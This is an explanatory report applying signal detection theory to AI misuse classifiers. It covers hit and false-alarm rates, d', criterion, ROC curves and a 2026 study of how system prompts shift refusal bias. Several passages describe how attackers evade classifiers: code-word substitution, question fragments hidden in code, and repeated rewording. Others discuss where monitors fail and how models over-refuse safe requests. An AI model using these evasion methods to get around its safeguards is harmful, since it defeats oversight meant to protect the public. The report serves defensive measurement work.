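# Signal Detection Measures for AI Misuse Classifiers: Sensitivity, Thresholds and Unavoidable Error

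## What does a misuse classifier decide, and how can it be wrong?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores exchanges between a person and an AI model for signs of harmful use, such as a request for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. If the score is high enough, the classifier flags the exchange, and in many systems the main model then stops answering. The classifier can err by letting a harmful exchange through or by flagging a harmless one. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, can measure both errors. It also separates how well a classifier distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones and how readily it flags an exchange, which are easy to confuse.

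When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse" and prevent the main model from responding. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, and to a user, these refusals and classifier blocks can look identical. For software that calls Fable 5 directly, Anthropic reports both as a "refusal" and adds a category that shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the company released its Astra model, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. This report covers the classifiers around the model.

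### Where the classifier sits

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier on the request and another on the answer. The company called them Constitutional Classifiers because it generated their training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what the model may and may not help with. The request classifier can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, and the answer classifier can catch harmful content that the request gave no hint of. The system is weak against attacks that can be recognized only when the request and answer are read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant chemical reagents, so that the answer, read alone, appeared to be about flavorings.

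In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier". It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the main model generates its answer, it scores the growing text in small batches, each time together with the prompt, so a flag can cut an answer off in the middle. The paper also uses probes, which are very small classifiers whose input is the main model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes as it writes.

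A misuse classifier can inspect much more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI also looks across requests, so what it assesses is sometimes closer to an account than to a single exchange. It explains on a help page that an account that has recently sent many risky-looking questions about cybersecurity or biology may face extra checks on every request for a time, whatever the subject.

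### What follows a flag

The most obvious consequence is a refusal, which leaves the user with no answer or only part of one. Fable 5 has a milder version called fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose. In the Claude apps, flagged biology questions currently go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged questions about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal. That seems right for most people, but less so for a biologist who chose Fable 5 for its ability in biology.

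A flag may also lead only to closer inspection. In the two-stage systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a stronger one that uses more, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage mostly wastes computing time. OpenAI similarly holds back some answers while it runs additional checks, then releases or withholds them.

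People review flagged conversations when the stakes are higher. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with threats of violence, describes trained reviewers who examine a flagged conversation in context, along with the account's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, send it on for a more detailed review or ban the user. The company says it uses reviewers because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

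Action against an account is the heaviest consequence. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the penalties for businesses that build products on GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If they continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also act against a product's individual end users. For a potential violation, it may only delay the answer while it runs more checks. For a "high confidence" violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Wrongly blocking a legitimate user does more harm than briefly delaying an answer, which is a good reason to require much stronger evidence for a block.

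### From a score to a decision

"Stronger evidence" has an exact meaning in signal detection theory. Landy's textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with an observer on a foggy street at night, who hears something like footsteps, sees a faint outline and has to decide whether somebody is there. In the theory, the observer combines all the clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next because the fog, the sounds and the observer's own nerves vary. So the number is sometimes high when the street is empty and sometimes low when somebody is there. To turn the number into a yes or a no, the observer needs a cut-off, called a criterion.

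A misuse classifier gives each request a score and flags the request if the score is above a threshold. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that a student's question about how nerve agents affect the body scores 0.35, a novelist's question about an undetectable poison scores 0.60, and a request for the steps to make a nerve agent scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 flags only the request for steps, a threshold of 0.5 also flags the novelist's question, and a threshold of 0.3 flags all three. The person who sets the threshold changes which requests are flagged without changing the classifier.

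Developers often choose the threshold by first deciding how much error or workload they are willing to accept. Cunningham and colleagues ran their exchange classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and set the threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of them. For the first stage of a two-stage system, they instead used records of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards, and set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of those attacks. About 10% of all traffic then went on to the second stage, which is tolerable for a second check but would be far too much to refuse.

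### The four outcomes

Each exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for 1,000 invented exchanges, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 false alarms | 931 correct passes | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

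All the basic rates come from this table, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The hit rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The miss rate is the remainder, 4 of 20, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
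- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 65 of 1,000, or 6.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

Three out of four flags in the table are mistakes, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The classifier labels 94.7% of exchanges correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would label 98% correctly.

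Lowering the threshold moves exchanges in both rows from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. With this classifier, it might produce 18 hits instead of 16, and 112 false alarms instead of 49. Whether two more hits are worth 63 more false alarms depends on how much harm a miss causes and how a flag affects the person who receives it, neither of which the table shows.

The table also depends on knowing which exchanges were harmful. In live traffic, the developer knows only the totals in the bottom row, 65 flagged and 935 not flagged. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking the 65, but to find the four misses they would have to search the other 935, and real services have far more traffic than this. Developers therefore tend to publish flag rates from live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system, reported that the classifiers raised refusals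 by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic later described this figure as an increase in refusals of *harmless* queries, which would make it a false-alarm rate. For any classifier that does better than chance, the flag rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so this mislabeling does not make the system look better than it is. The two rates are close when few exchanges are harmful. In the table, the flag rate is 6.5% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

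The word "sensitivity" has two meanings. In medicine, as Landy notes, a test's sensitivity is its hit rate, the probability that it detects the disease in a patient who has it. (Its "specificity" is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.) In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless cases lie, and is written d', pronounced "d-prime". A high hit rate doesn't show that a test can tell the two kinds of case apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which a participant sees 25 faces again and has to say whether each one is familiar. A person with total amnesia who says yes to everything scores 25 out of 25. A classifier that flags every exchange likewise has a perfect hit rate, even though it cannot tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. From here on, "sensitivity" means d', and "hit rate"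 is used for the medical sense.

### Where the theory came from

In 1860, decades before radar, Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that errors of judgement come from noise. He argued that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, because of random variation in the nervous system. A person will therefore sometimes misjudge which of two similar weights is heavier, and the frequency of these mistakes shows how well the person can tell the weights apart.

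The theory grew directly out of engineering. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to communications and radar equipment in the first half of the twentieth century. A radar operator had to judge whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise in the receiver. The operator could miss a bomber, which could be catastrophic, or raise a false alarm and send up fighters unnecessarily. By the late 1940s engineers could calculate the chance of detecting an echo of a given strength, and in 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a general mathematical treatment.

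Psychologists took up signal detection theory almost at once. People's responses to very faint lights and sounds did not fit the traditional view that each sense has a fixed threshold below which a person perceives nothing. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the new theory to vision in 1954. They argued that an observer who reports more faint lights than another may have better eyes or may just be more willing to say yes, and that experiments can distinguish the two. David Green and Swets brought the work together in a 1966 textbook. Medical researchers adopted the same analysis in the 1970s and 1980s to judge diagnostic tests, and it is now standard in machine learning too.

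Harmful requests to an AI service are rare, and each one calls for a yes-or-no decision based on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic points out that the same question can be useful when a security professional or a biologist asks it and dangerous when someone else does. No threshold can cleanly separate harmful requests from legitimate ones when their wording is identical.

Detecting misuse is harder in one respect than detecting a faint tone in a laboratory or a tumour on a scan, because attackers adapt to the classifier. Wartime radar, which had to cope with jamming, is a closer comparison. A person who wants forbidden help from an AI model can see that a request failed, reword it and try again until the score falls below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who cut a question into fragments, hid them as functions throughout some computer code, and asked the model to reassemble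 the question and answer it. A hit rate measured on last month's attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of the hit rate on next month's.

Disguising a request does make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, known as GPQA Diamond, first in plain form and then under two attacks of this kind. The model answered 74.2% correctly at first, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way therefore gets noticeably worse help. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because they take the gap between 49% and 32.3% as a sign that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and that attackers can probably find ones that reduce it even less.

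## How does signal detection theory separate sensitivity from criterion?

The hypothetical classifier in the table of outcomes caught 80% of harmful exchanges and flagged 5% of harmless ones. Lowering its threshold raised these rates to 90% and about 11%, so neither rate alone shows whether the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recount that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. Radiologists were then told to check all the images with a low criterion and recheck the positive ones with a high criterion, much as a two-stage misuse classifier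 does.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

In the standard model, the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the average set at 0 for convenience. Scores are measured in standard deviations, which describe spread; about two thirds of the harmless scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.

The scores of harmful exchanges follow a second bell curve with the same spread and a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d'. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the score carries no information about harm. If d' is 2, the curves still overlap considerably.

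The threshold is a point t on the same axis, and the classifier flags everything to the right of it. The area under the harmless curve to the right of t is the false-alarm rate, and the area under the harmful curve to the right of t is the hit rate. Moving t to the left raises both. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires reducing the overlap between the curves, by moving them apart or making them narrower.

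Real classifier scores rarely form two bell curves of equal spread. Scores between 0 and 1 often pile up at the two ends. The model can still apply, because which exchanges a classifier flags depends only on the order of the scores, so one can stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that preserves their order. The model requires only that a single rescaling of this kind can turn both sets of scores into bell curves of equal spread.

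### The formulas for d' and c

Two functions connect the curves to the rates. Φ(x), pronounced "phi of x", is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, so Φ(−1.64) is 0.05. Its inverse, written Φ⁻¹ or z, converts a share back to a point, so z(0.05) is −1.64 and z(0.5) is 0. H stands for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate.

Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the share of harmless scores above t equals Φ(−t), and therefore z(FA) = −t. The harmful curve has the same shape but sits d' further to the right, so the share of harmful scores above t is Φ(d' − t), and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes t:

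d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Moving the threshold changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but it shifts their z-values by the same amount, so the difference between the z-values, which measures sensitivity, does not change.

The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, which lies at d'/2:

c = t − d'/2 = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

At c = 0 the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A negative c means the classifier flags more readily, and a positive c means it requires more evidence. Definitions of the criterion vary. Landy measures it from the harmless average, which makes it the t used here, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign. A published value of c is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

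For the classifier in the table, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a d' of about 2.5 and a c of 0.40. Lowering the threshold changes c to −0.04 but leaves d' at about 2.5, so the classifier's sensitivity has not improved.

### Two classifiers compared

The same calculation can compare two classifiers. Suppose a developer tests classifiers A and B on the same exchanges and finds the rates in the first two rows of this table.

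| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 2.054 |
| z(FA) | −1.282 | −0.524 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.76 |

A and B have practically the same sensitivity. B misses fewer harmful exchanges than A (2% versus 10%) only because it flags exchanges more readily. If the developer lowered A's threshold until A, like B, flagged 30% of harmless exchanges, A would catch 97.9% of harmful ones.

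Simpler measures are misleading here, and in opposite directions. B looks better by hit rate alone. A looks better by hit rate minus false-alarm rate (0.80, against 0.68 for B) and by the percentage of correct decisions on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges (90%, against 84% for B). Stanislaw and Todorov list all three among the measures that mix sensitivity with criterion.

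Confusing sensitivity with criterion can lead to the wrong fix. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. The remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. A developer whose classifier misses too many attacks can lower the threshold if more false alarms would be acceptable. Otherwise, the developer has to improve the classifier's scores, for example with better training data or by letting the classifier see more of the conversation.

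A setting expected to move only the criterion can also change sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) examined temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Three small models answered factual questions, and the study measured how well the probability that a model gave its own answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli had predicted that temperature would shift the criterion but not sensitivity. Both changed, because a different temperature also produces different answers. Changing the instructions or the model that produces the scores can also change sensitivity, but moving a cut-off on scores already computed cannot.

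### The ROC curve and the area under it

Rearranging the formula for d' gives the hit rate that a classifier of known sensitivity will reach at any false-alarm rate:

H = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FA) + d')

Plotting H against FA for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When d' is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal on which the two rates are always equal. As d' grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Sensitivity determines which curve a classifier is on, and the criterion determines where on that curve it operates. A and B are at different points on almost exactly the same curve.

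The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole of it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the two-curve model, the difference between two such scores is itself normally distributed. Its average is d' and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

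AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

Classifier A has an AUC of 0.965, meaning that, given one harmful and one harmless exchange, it would rank them correctly 96.5% of the time. This comparison uses no threshold, so the AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set.

### What a demanding target requires

An AUC of 0.965 is far from sufficient when false alarms must be very rare. Suppose a developer wants to catch 99% of harmful exchanges while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. Developers do aim for false-alarm rates close to this. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.001) is −3.09, so the required d' is about 5.4, more than twice that of A or B.

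The next table shows what the ROC equation gives for classifiers of increasing sensitivity.

| d' | AUC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | Hit rate at 1% | Hit rate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| 2.56 | 0.965 | 90% | 59% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 95% | 82% |
| 5.42 | 0.9999 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

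Classifier A catches 90% of harmful exchanges at its present threshold. If the developer set the threshold to allow only 0.1% false alarms, A would catch only 30%. If the developer set it to catch 99% of harmful exchanges, A would also flag 41% of harmless ones. No threshold brings A close to both targets.

The AUC rises by less than 0.02 between a d' of 3 and a d' of 5.42, the range that matters most here, while the hit rate at 0.1% false alarms more than doubles. Two classifiers with similar AUCs, such as 0.98 and 0.998, may therefore perform very differently in use.

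### When an observed rate is 0 or 1

If a test produces no misses or no false alarms, the formula for d' gives no finite value, because z(1) is infinity and z(0) is negative infinity. The classifier is very unlikely to be perfect. The test was probably too small to include one of its rare mistakes.

The log-linear correction is a widely used remedy. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 0.5 to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of harmful exchanges tested and 1 to the number of harmless ones, before the rates are calculated. Advocates apply it to every data set, even when no rate is extreme.

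Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with an alternative that Stanislaw and Todorov describe as the most common remedy. The alternative changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of a true d' from 0 to 3, several thresholds and between 20 and 400 trials. The log-linear estimate was usually closer to the true d', and its average was always too low, whereas the alternative could err in either direction. With a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 under the log-linear correction and 3.12 under the alternative. For a safety measure, it is better to underestimate d' than to overestimate it.

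Even after correction, d' depends partly on how many harmful exchanges the test contains. If a classifier flags 5 of 1,000 harmless exchanges and every harmful one, its corrected d' is about 4.9 with 50 harmful exchanges, 5.4 with 200 and 6.0 with 2,000. Hautus also found that the bias grows as the threshold moves away from the midpoint. The lowest false-alarm rate he examined was 5%, fifty times the 0.1% at which a misuse classifier may operate.

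### When the two spreads differ

Everything so far assumes bell curves of equal spread. If that assumption fails, d' changes with the threshold and no longer measures sensitivity alone. One pair of rates is not enough to detect this, since some value of d' fits any pair. Psychologists therefore ask people to rate their confidence in each answer, and treat each confidence level as a separate threshold. A classifier's score is already a fine-grained rating, so a developer can calculate both rates at hundreds of thresholds from one test.

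If the assumption holds, d' should be about the same at each threshold. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*, a study of a listening test, applies this check to individual listeners and shows one who passes and one who clearly fails. An equivalent check is to plot z(H) against z(FA); under the equal-spread model, this z-transformed ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1. If both curves are normal but differ in spread, the line is still straight, but its slope is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores. A slope below 1 therefore means that the harmful scores are more spread out.

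Slopes below 1 are common when people try to detect faint signals. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median of 0.86 in one such experiment, and *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* advises caution with d' in detection tasks for this reason. In Cacioli's study of language models, the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. It was roughly 0.5 to 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions and closer to 0.8 for the one without that training. Those models were judging factual answers, so the numbers do not carry over to misuse classifiers. A similar pattern is plausible there, though, because harmful requests range from blatant to carefully disguised, while most harmless traffic is on unrelated subjects.

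The measure d_a allows for unequal spread. With s for the slope of the line,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(FA)]

The measure d_a is the distance between the averages divided by the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d'. For normal curves, the AUC is Φ(d_a/√2). Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein strongly advocate a version of d_a for research on memory. In *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures*, they report that simulations found every commonly used sensitivity measure to be confounded with bias. By their account, the only valid measure was the version of d_a that they had proposed.

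An invented classifier C shows how much unequal spread can matter. Its harmful scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so s is 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, C catches 91% of harmful exchanges and its d' is 2.64. At 0.1%, it catches 68% and its d' is 3.55. Its d_a is 2.53 at both rates. A developer who measured C at 10% and assumed equal spread would predict a hit rate of only 33% at 0.1%, about half the true rate.

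When the aim is to catch nearly everything, the equal-spread model errs in the other direction. It predicts that C would have to flag 38% of harmless exchanges to reach 99% hits, but C actually has to flag 74%, because its harmful curve is so wide that some harmful exchanges score lower than most harmless ones. Landy points out that curves with unequal spread also cross twice, so an extremely low score is also more likely to come from the wider curve, and an ideal observer would say "yes" at both ends of the scale. It would be odd to flag a request because it looks exceptionally innocent, so a developer who found this pattern should probably look for something that the score doesn't measure.

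### Heavy tails and mixtures

Real scores may not follow normal curves, however they are rescaled. In Cacioli's data, two methods of estimating the ratio of the spreads produced noticeably different values, 0.63 and 0.88 for one of the models, which indicates some departure from normal curves. For misuse classifiers, such a departure matters most in the upper tail of the harmless scores, where a strict threshold lies.

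Suppose a classifier has a d' of 4, and one harmless exchange in 200 comes from someone like a toxicologist or a security tester. The scores of these exchanges centre on 3 instead of 0. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic now flags about 0.33%. Raising the threshold to get back to 0.1% lowers the hit rate from 82% to 55%. Yet the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.996, and the d' calculated at a false-alarm rate of 10% is still 3.97, so a developer who measured only at that rate would not notice the problem.

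*Imagery*, a paper on mental images and the detection of faint signals, re-examines an older laboratory experiment whose z-transformed ROC was quite straight at false-alarm rates above 2% but strongly curved between 0.5% and 2%. A straight line through the easily measured part of the range is therefore weak evidence about the curve at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The harmful scores can be a mixture too. "Misuse" covers many activities, and a classifier may be much better at recognizing some than others. Suppose that half the harmful exchanges in a test are blatant, with scores that average 5, and half are disguised, with scores that average 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier catches 99.6% of the blatant exchanges and 9% of the disguised ones. The overall hit rate is 54%, which gives a d' of 2.4, a value that describes neither group. Lowering the threshold until 10% of harmless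 exchanges are flagged raises the hit rate only to 69%, because nearly all the remaining misses are disguised.

Now suppose that 90% of the harmful test exchanges are blatant. At the same threshold as before, with 1% false alarms, the hit rate is 91% and d' is 3.6, although only the test has changed. Cacioli also found that sensitivity on the factual questions varied by subject. For one model, d_a ranged from 1.43 on science and technology to 2.34 on its best subject. Reporting each kind of misuse separately avoids this problem if the test has enough examples of each.

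### When the sender adapts

Attackers who reword their requests to avoid a flag move the harmful curve towards the harmless one. If they lower their scores by one standard deviation on average, classifier A's hit rate drops from 90% to 61% and its d' from 2.56 to 1.56, although the classifier hasn't changed and its false-alarm rate is still 10%.

The calculated criterion also changes, from 0 to 0.50, as if someone had raised the threshold for flagging. It changes because c is measured from the midpoint between the averages, and the midpoint has moved. The threshold measured from the harmless average, as Landy measures it, stays at 1.28. For a classifier under attack, that measure more accurately describes what the developer did.

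Adaptation by attackers also reduces the benefit of lowering the threshold. On a fixed set of attacks, moving A to B's operating point cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2%. But attackers who keep rewording may get past the new threshold too, so the number of successful attacks may fall by much less than the fixed test implies. The lower threshold still helps, because attackers need heavier disguises and more attempts, each of which may attract attention. An ROC curve drawn from old attacks has the same weakness as a single d', since both describe only the attacks in the test.

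### Choosing between d' and the whole curve

According to *Triangles in ROC space* (1996), calculating d' from a single pair of rates requires an assumption about the distributions. The area under the ROC curve needs no such assumption, but it requires the whole curve. In 1964 Pollack and Norman proposed a measure called A', which was meant to estimate the area from a single pair of rates without assuming anything about the distributions. It became popular, but Stanislaw and Todorov regard it as problematic and prefer an area based on several thresholds.

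For a misuse classifier, d' can help check whether a change in the hit rate could be due to the threshold alone. This check works best when both measurements come from the same test exchanges, the false-alarm rates are not far apart, and d' has proved roughly constant across the thresholds in between. The d' a target requires, such as the 5.4 above, also gives a quick, rough idea of how difficult the target is, but it does not guarantee that a particular classifier will meet it.

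When classifiers differ in spread, their ROC curves can cross, so comparing them requires the whole curve. Suppose classifier D has equal spreads and a d' of 2.64. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, C and D catch the same share of harmful exchanges, and D has the slightly higher AUC, 0.969 against 0.963. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, C catches twice as many harmful exchanges as D, but D reaches a 99% hit rate with far fewer false alarms than C. The better choice depends on where the developer intends to operate, which depends on how rare misuse is and how much harm each kind of error does. A developer who has settled on a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs the hit rate at that point, measured for each kind of misuse, more than any average over the rest of the curve.

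## When a model refuses more, has it become better at telling harm apart?

A language model that refuses more harmful requests after extra training often refuses more harmless ones too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes small models trained on toxic requests paired with refusals. After training, two of them resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their rejection rate for requests that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. Rates of 90% and 20% correspond to a d' of about 2.1. A rise in refusals alone does not show whether the training improved the models' sensitivity, because that depends on what both rates were before it.

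Several studies in 2026 used signal detection theory to answer this kind of question. They treated the language model itself as the detector, using its refusal, prediction or answer in place of a classifier's flag. None of them tested a separate misuse classifier.

### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

The largest of these studies concerns system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) kept the users' requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. Its eight families of prompts each had a different priority. One told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse requests that could enable harm, and others to ask for clarification, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives.

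Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. In the "refuse" family, vague prompts only told the model to be "safety-first", explicit prompts listed what to refuse, and the most detailed prompts also explained what to do in doubtful cases. Each combination had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

Ten of the 13 models responded to 850 requests under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes safe requests that look dangerous with unsafe ones. Refusing one of the 600 unsafe requests counted as a hit, and refusing one of the 250 safe ones counted as a false alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' and c with the formulas given earlier and applied the log-linear correction.

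The criterion c was lower with "refuse" prompts than with "answer" prompts in all 13 models, averaging 0.302 against 0.553. For a model with the average d' of about 2.37, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.1% to 6.9%.

Prompt family also affected d', but less than it affected c. Mean d' was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts, and most other pairs of families did not differ reliably. Although the gaps are similar in size (0.21 in d' and 0.25 in c), a shift of 0.25 in c moves the z-values of both rates by 0.25, while a gain of 0.21 in d', if split evenly, moves each by only about 0.1.

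Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse. The average c fell from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.435 under explicit ones and 0.363 under those with a fallback rule. The average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. The models may have refused more because the longer prompts mention refusal more often. Even in the "answer" family, the prompts with a fallback rule tell the model to refuse if a request is clearly harmful.

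### What the effect sizes mean

Gupta and Tanwisuth summarize these results with partial eta squared, which measures how much one factor matters. It is the variation that the factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and whatever the analysis leaves unexplained. A value of 0.080 for prompt family means that prompt family accounts for 8% of the variation that remains after setting aside differences between models and between clarity levels.

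The next table gives the published values and each factor's share of *all* the variation, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Factor | d': partial eta squared | d': share of all variation | c: partial eta squared | c: share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 91% | 0.942 | 91% |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.7% | 0.286 | 2.2% |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.1% | 0.188 | 1.3% |

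Prompt family affects the criterion more than it affects sensitivity on either measure. The choice of model affects both far more than the prompt does. A developer whose model refuses too readily can expect a new system prompt to help somewhat, but probably not to make it behave like a different model.

The small average effect on d' also doesn't show that prompts leave each model's sensitivity unchanged. The analysis assumes that a prompt family has the same effect on every model. If a prompt helps one model and harms another, the two changes partly cancel in the average and become part of the unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the differences in d' varied across models.

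### The ceiling on d' in a small test

Because of cost, the d' values for the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are based on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests per model, which is too few to show high sensitivity.

Suppose a test has 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, and a model refuses all the harmful ones and none of the others. The log-linear correction turns the hit rate into 15.5/16, or 96.9%, and the false-alarm rate into 0.5/16, or 3.1%. Their z-values are 1.863 and −1.863, so the corrected d' is about 3.7. This is the highest d' the test can produce, so a model that could sort a million requests without error would get the same result. The maximum rises slowly as the test grows.

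| Requests of each kind | d' with no errors | d' with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| 150 | 5.43 | 5.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.58 | 6.26 |

On a test with 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, one miss lowers d' by more than half a unit. A 99% hit rate with a 0.1% false alarm rate requires a d' of 5.4, and even a perfect score would not reach that value unless the test had nearly 150 requests of each kind.

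Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless has a published d' of 4.08, the highest of the 13 models. This is possible because Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled results from nine prompts, three wordings at each of three clarity levels, before calculating each value in a model's average. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, 20 safe and 8 unsafe. For those requests, the ceiling on d' is about 3.6 with a single prompt and 5.2 with nine pooled. Pooling raises the ceiling without adding requests. If the eight unsafe requests are easy for a model, it will probably refuse them under all nine prompts, but those refusals are little evidence of how it would handle a different unsafe request.

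The published ranking is therefore unreliable where it mixes the two groups. GPT-6 Astra scores 3.14, just above the 3.02 of Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model from Google, but Gemma's score is based on 850 requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that the different sets of requests limit such comparisons.

The main result holds despite this problem. Among the ten models that answered all 850 requests, partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.063 for d' and 0.360 for c, a wider gap than in the full analysis. On the 28 shared requests, the values were 0.060 and 0.215.

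### What counts as a refusal

The labels are a more serious concern. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that was also one of the 13 models under test, sorted every response into one of six categories. It was given the response but not the request. The categories included compliance, refusal, asking for clarification and "safe help", meaning a safe alternative or limited assistance.

As a check, one person labelled 105 of the frontier models' responses and agreed with the automated judge on 72. The person labelled 27 responses as safe help, and the judge gave 22 of these a different label, which accounts for two thirds of all the disagreements. Sixteen of the 22 don't affect d', because the judge labelled 15 as compliance and one as clarification, and both categories count as non-refusals, as safe help does. The other six do affect d', because the judge labelled them as refusals. A later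 review found that the human rater had also sometimes misapplied the categories, so the check does not measure the judge's accuracy.

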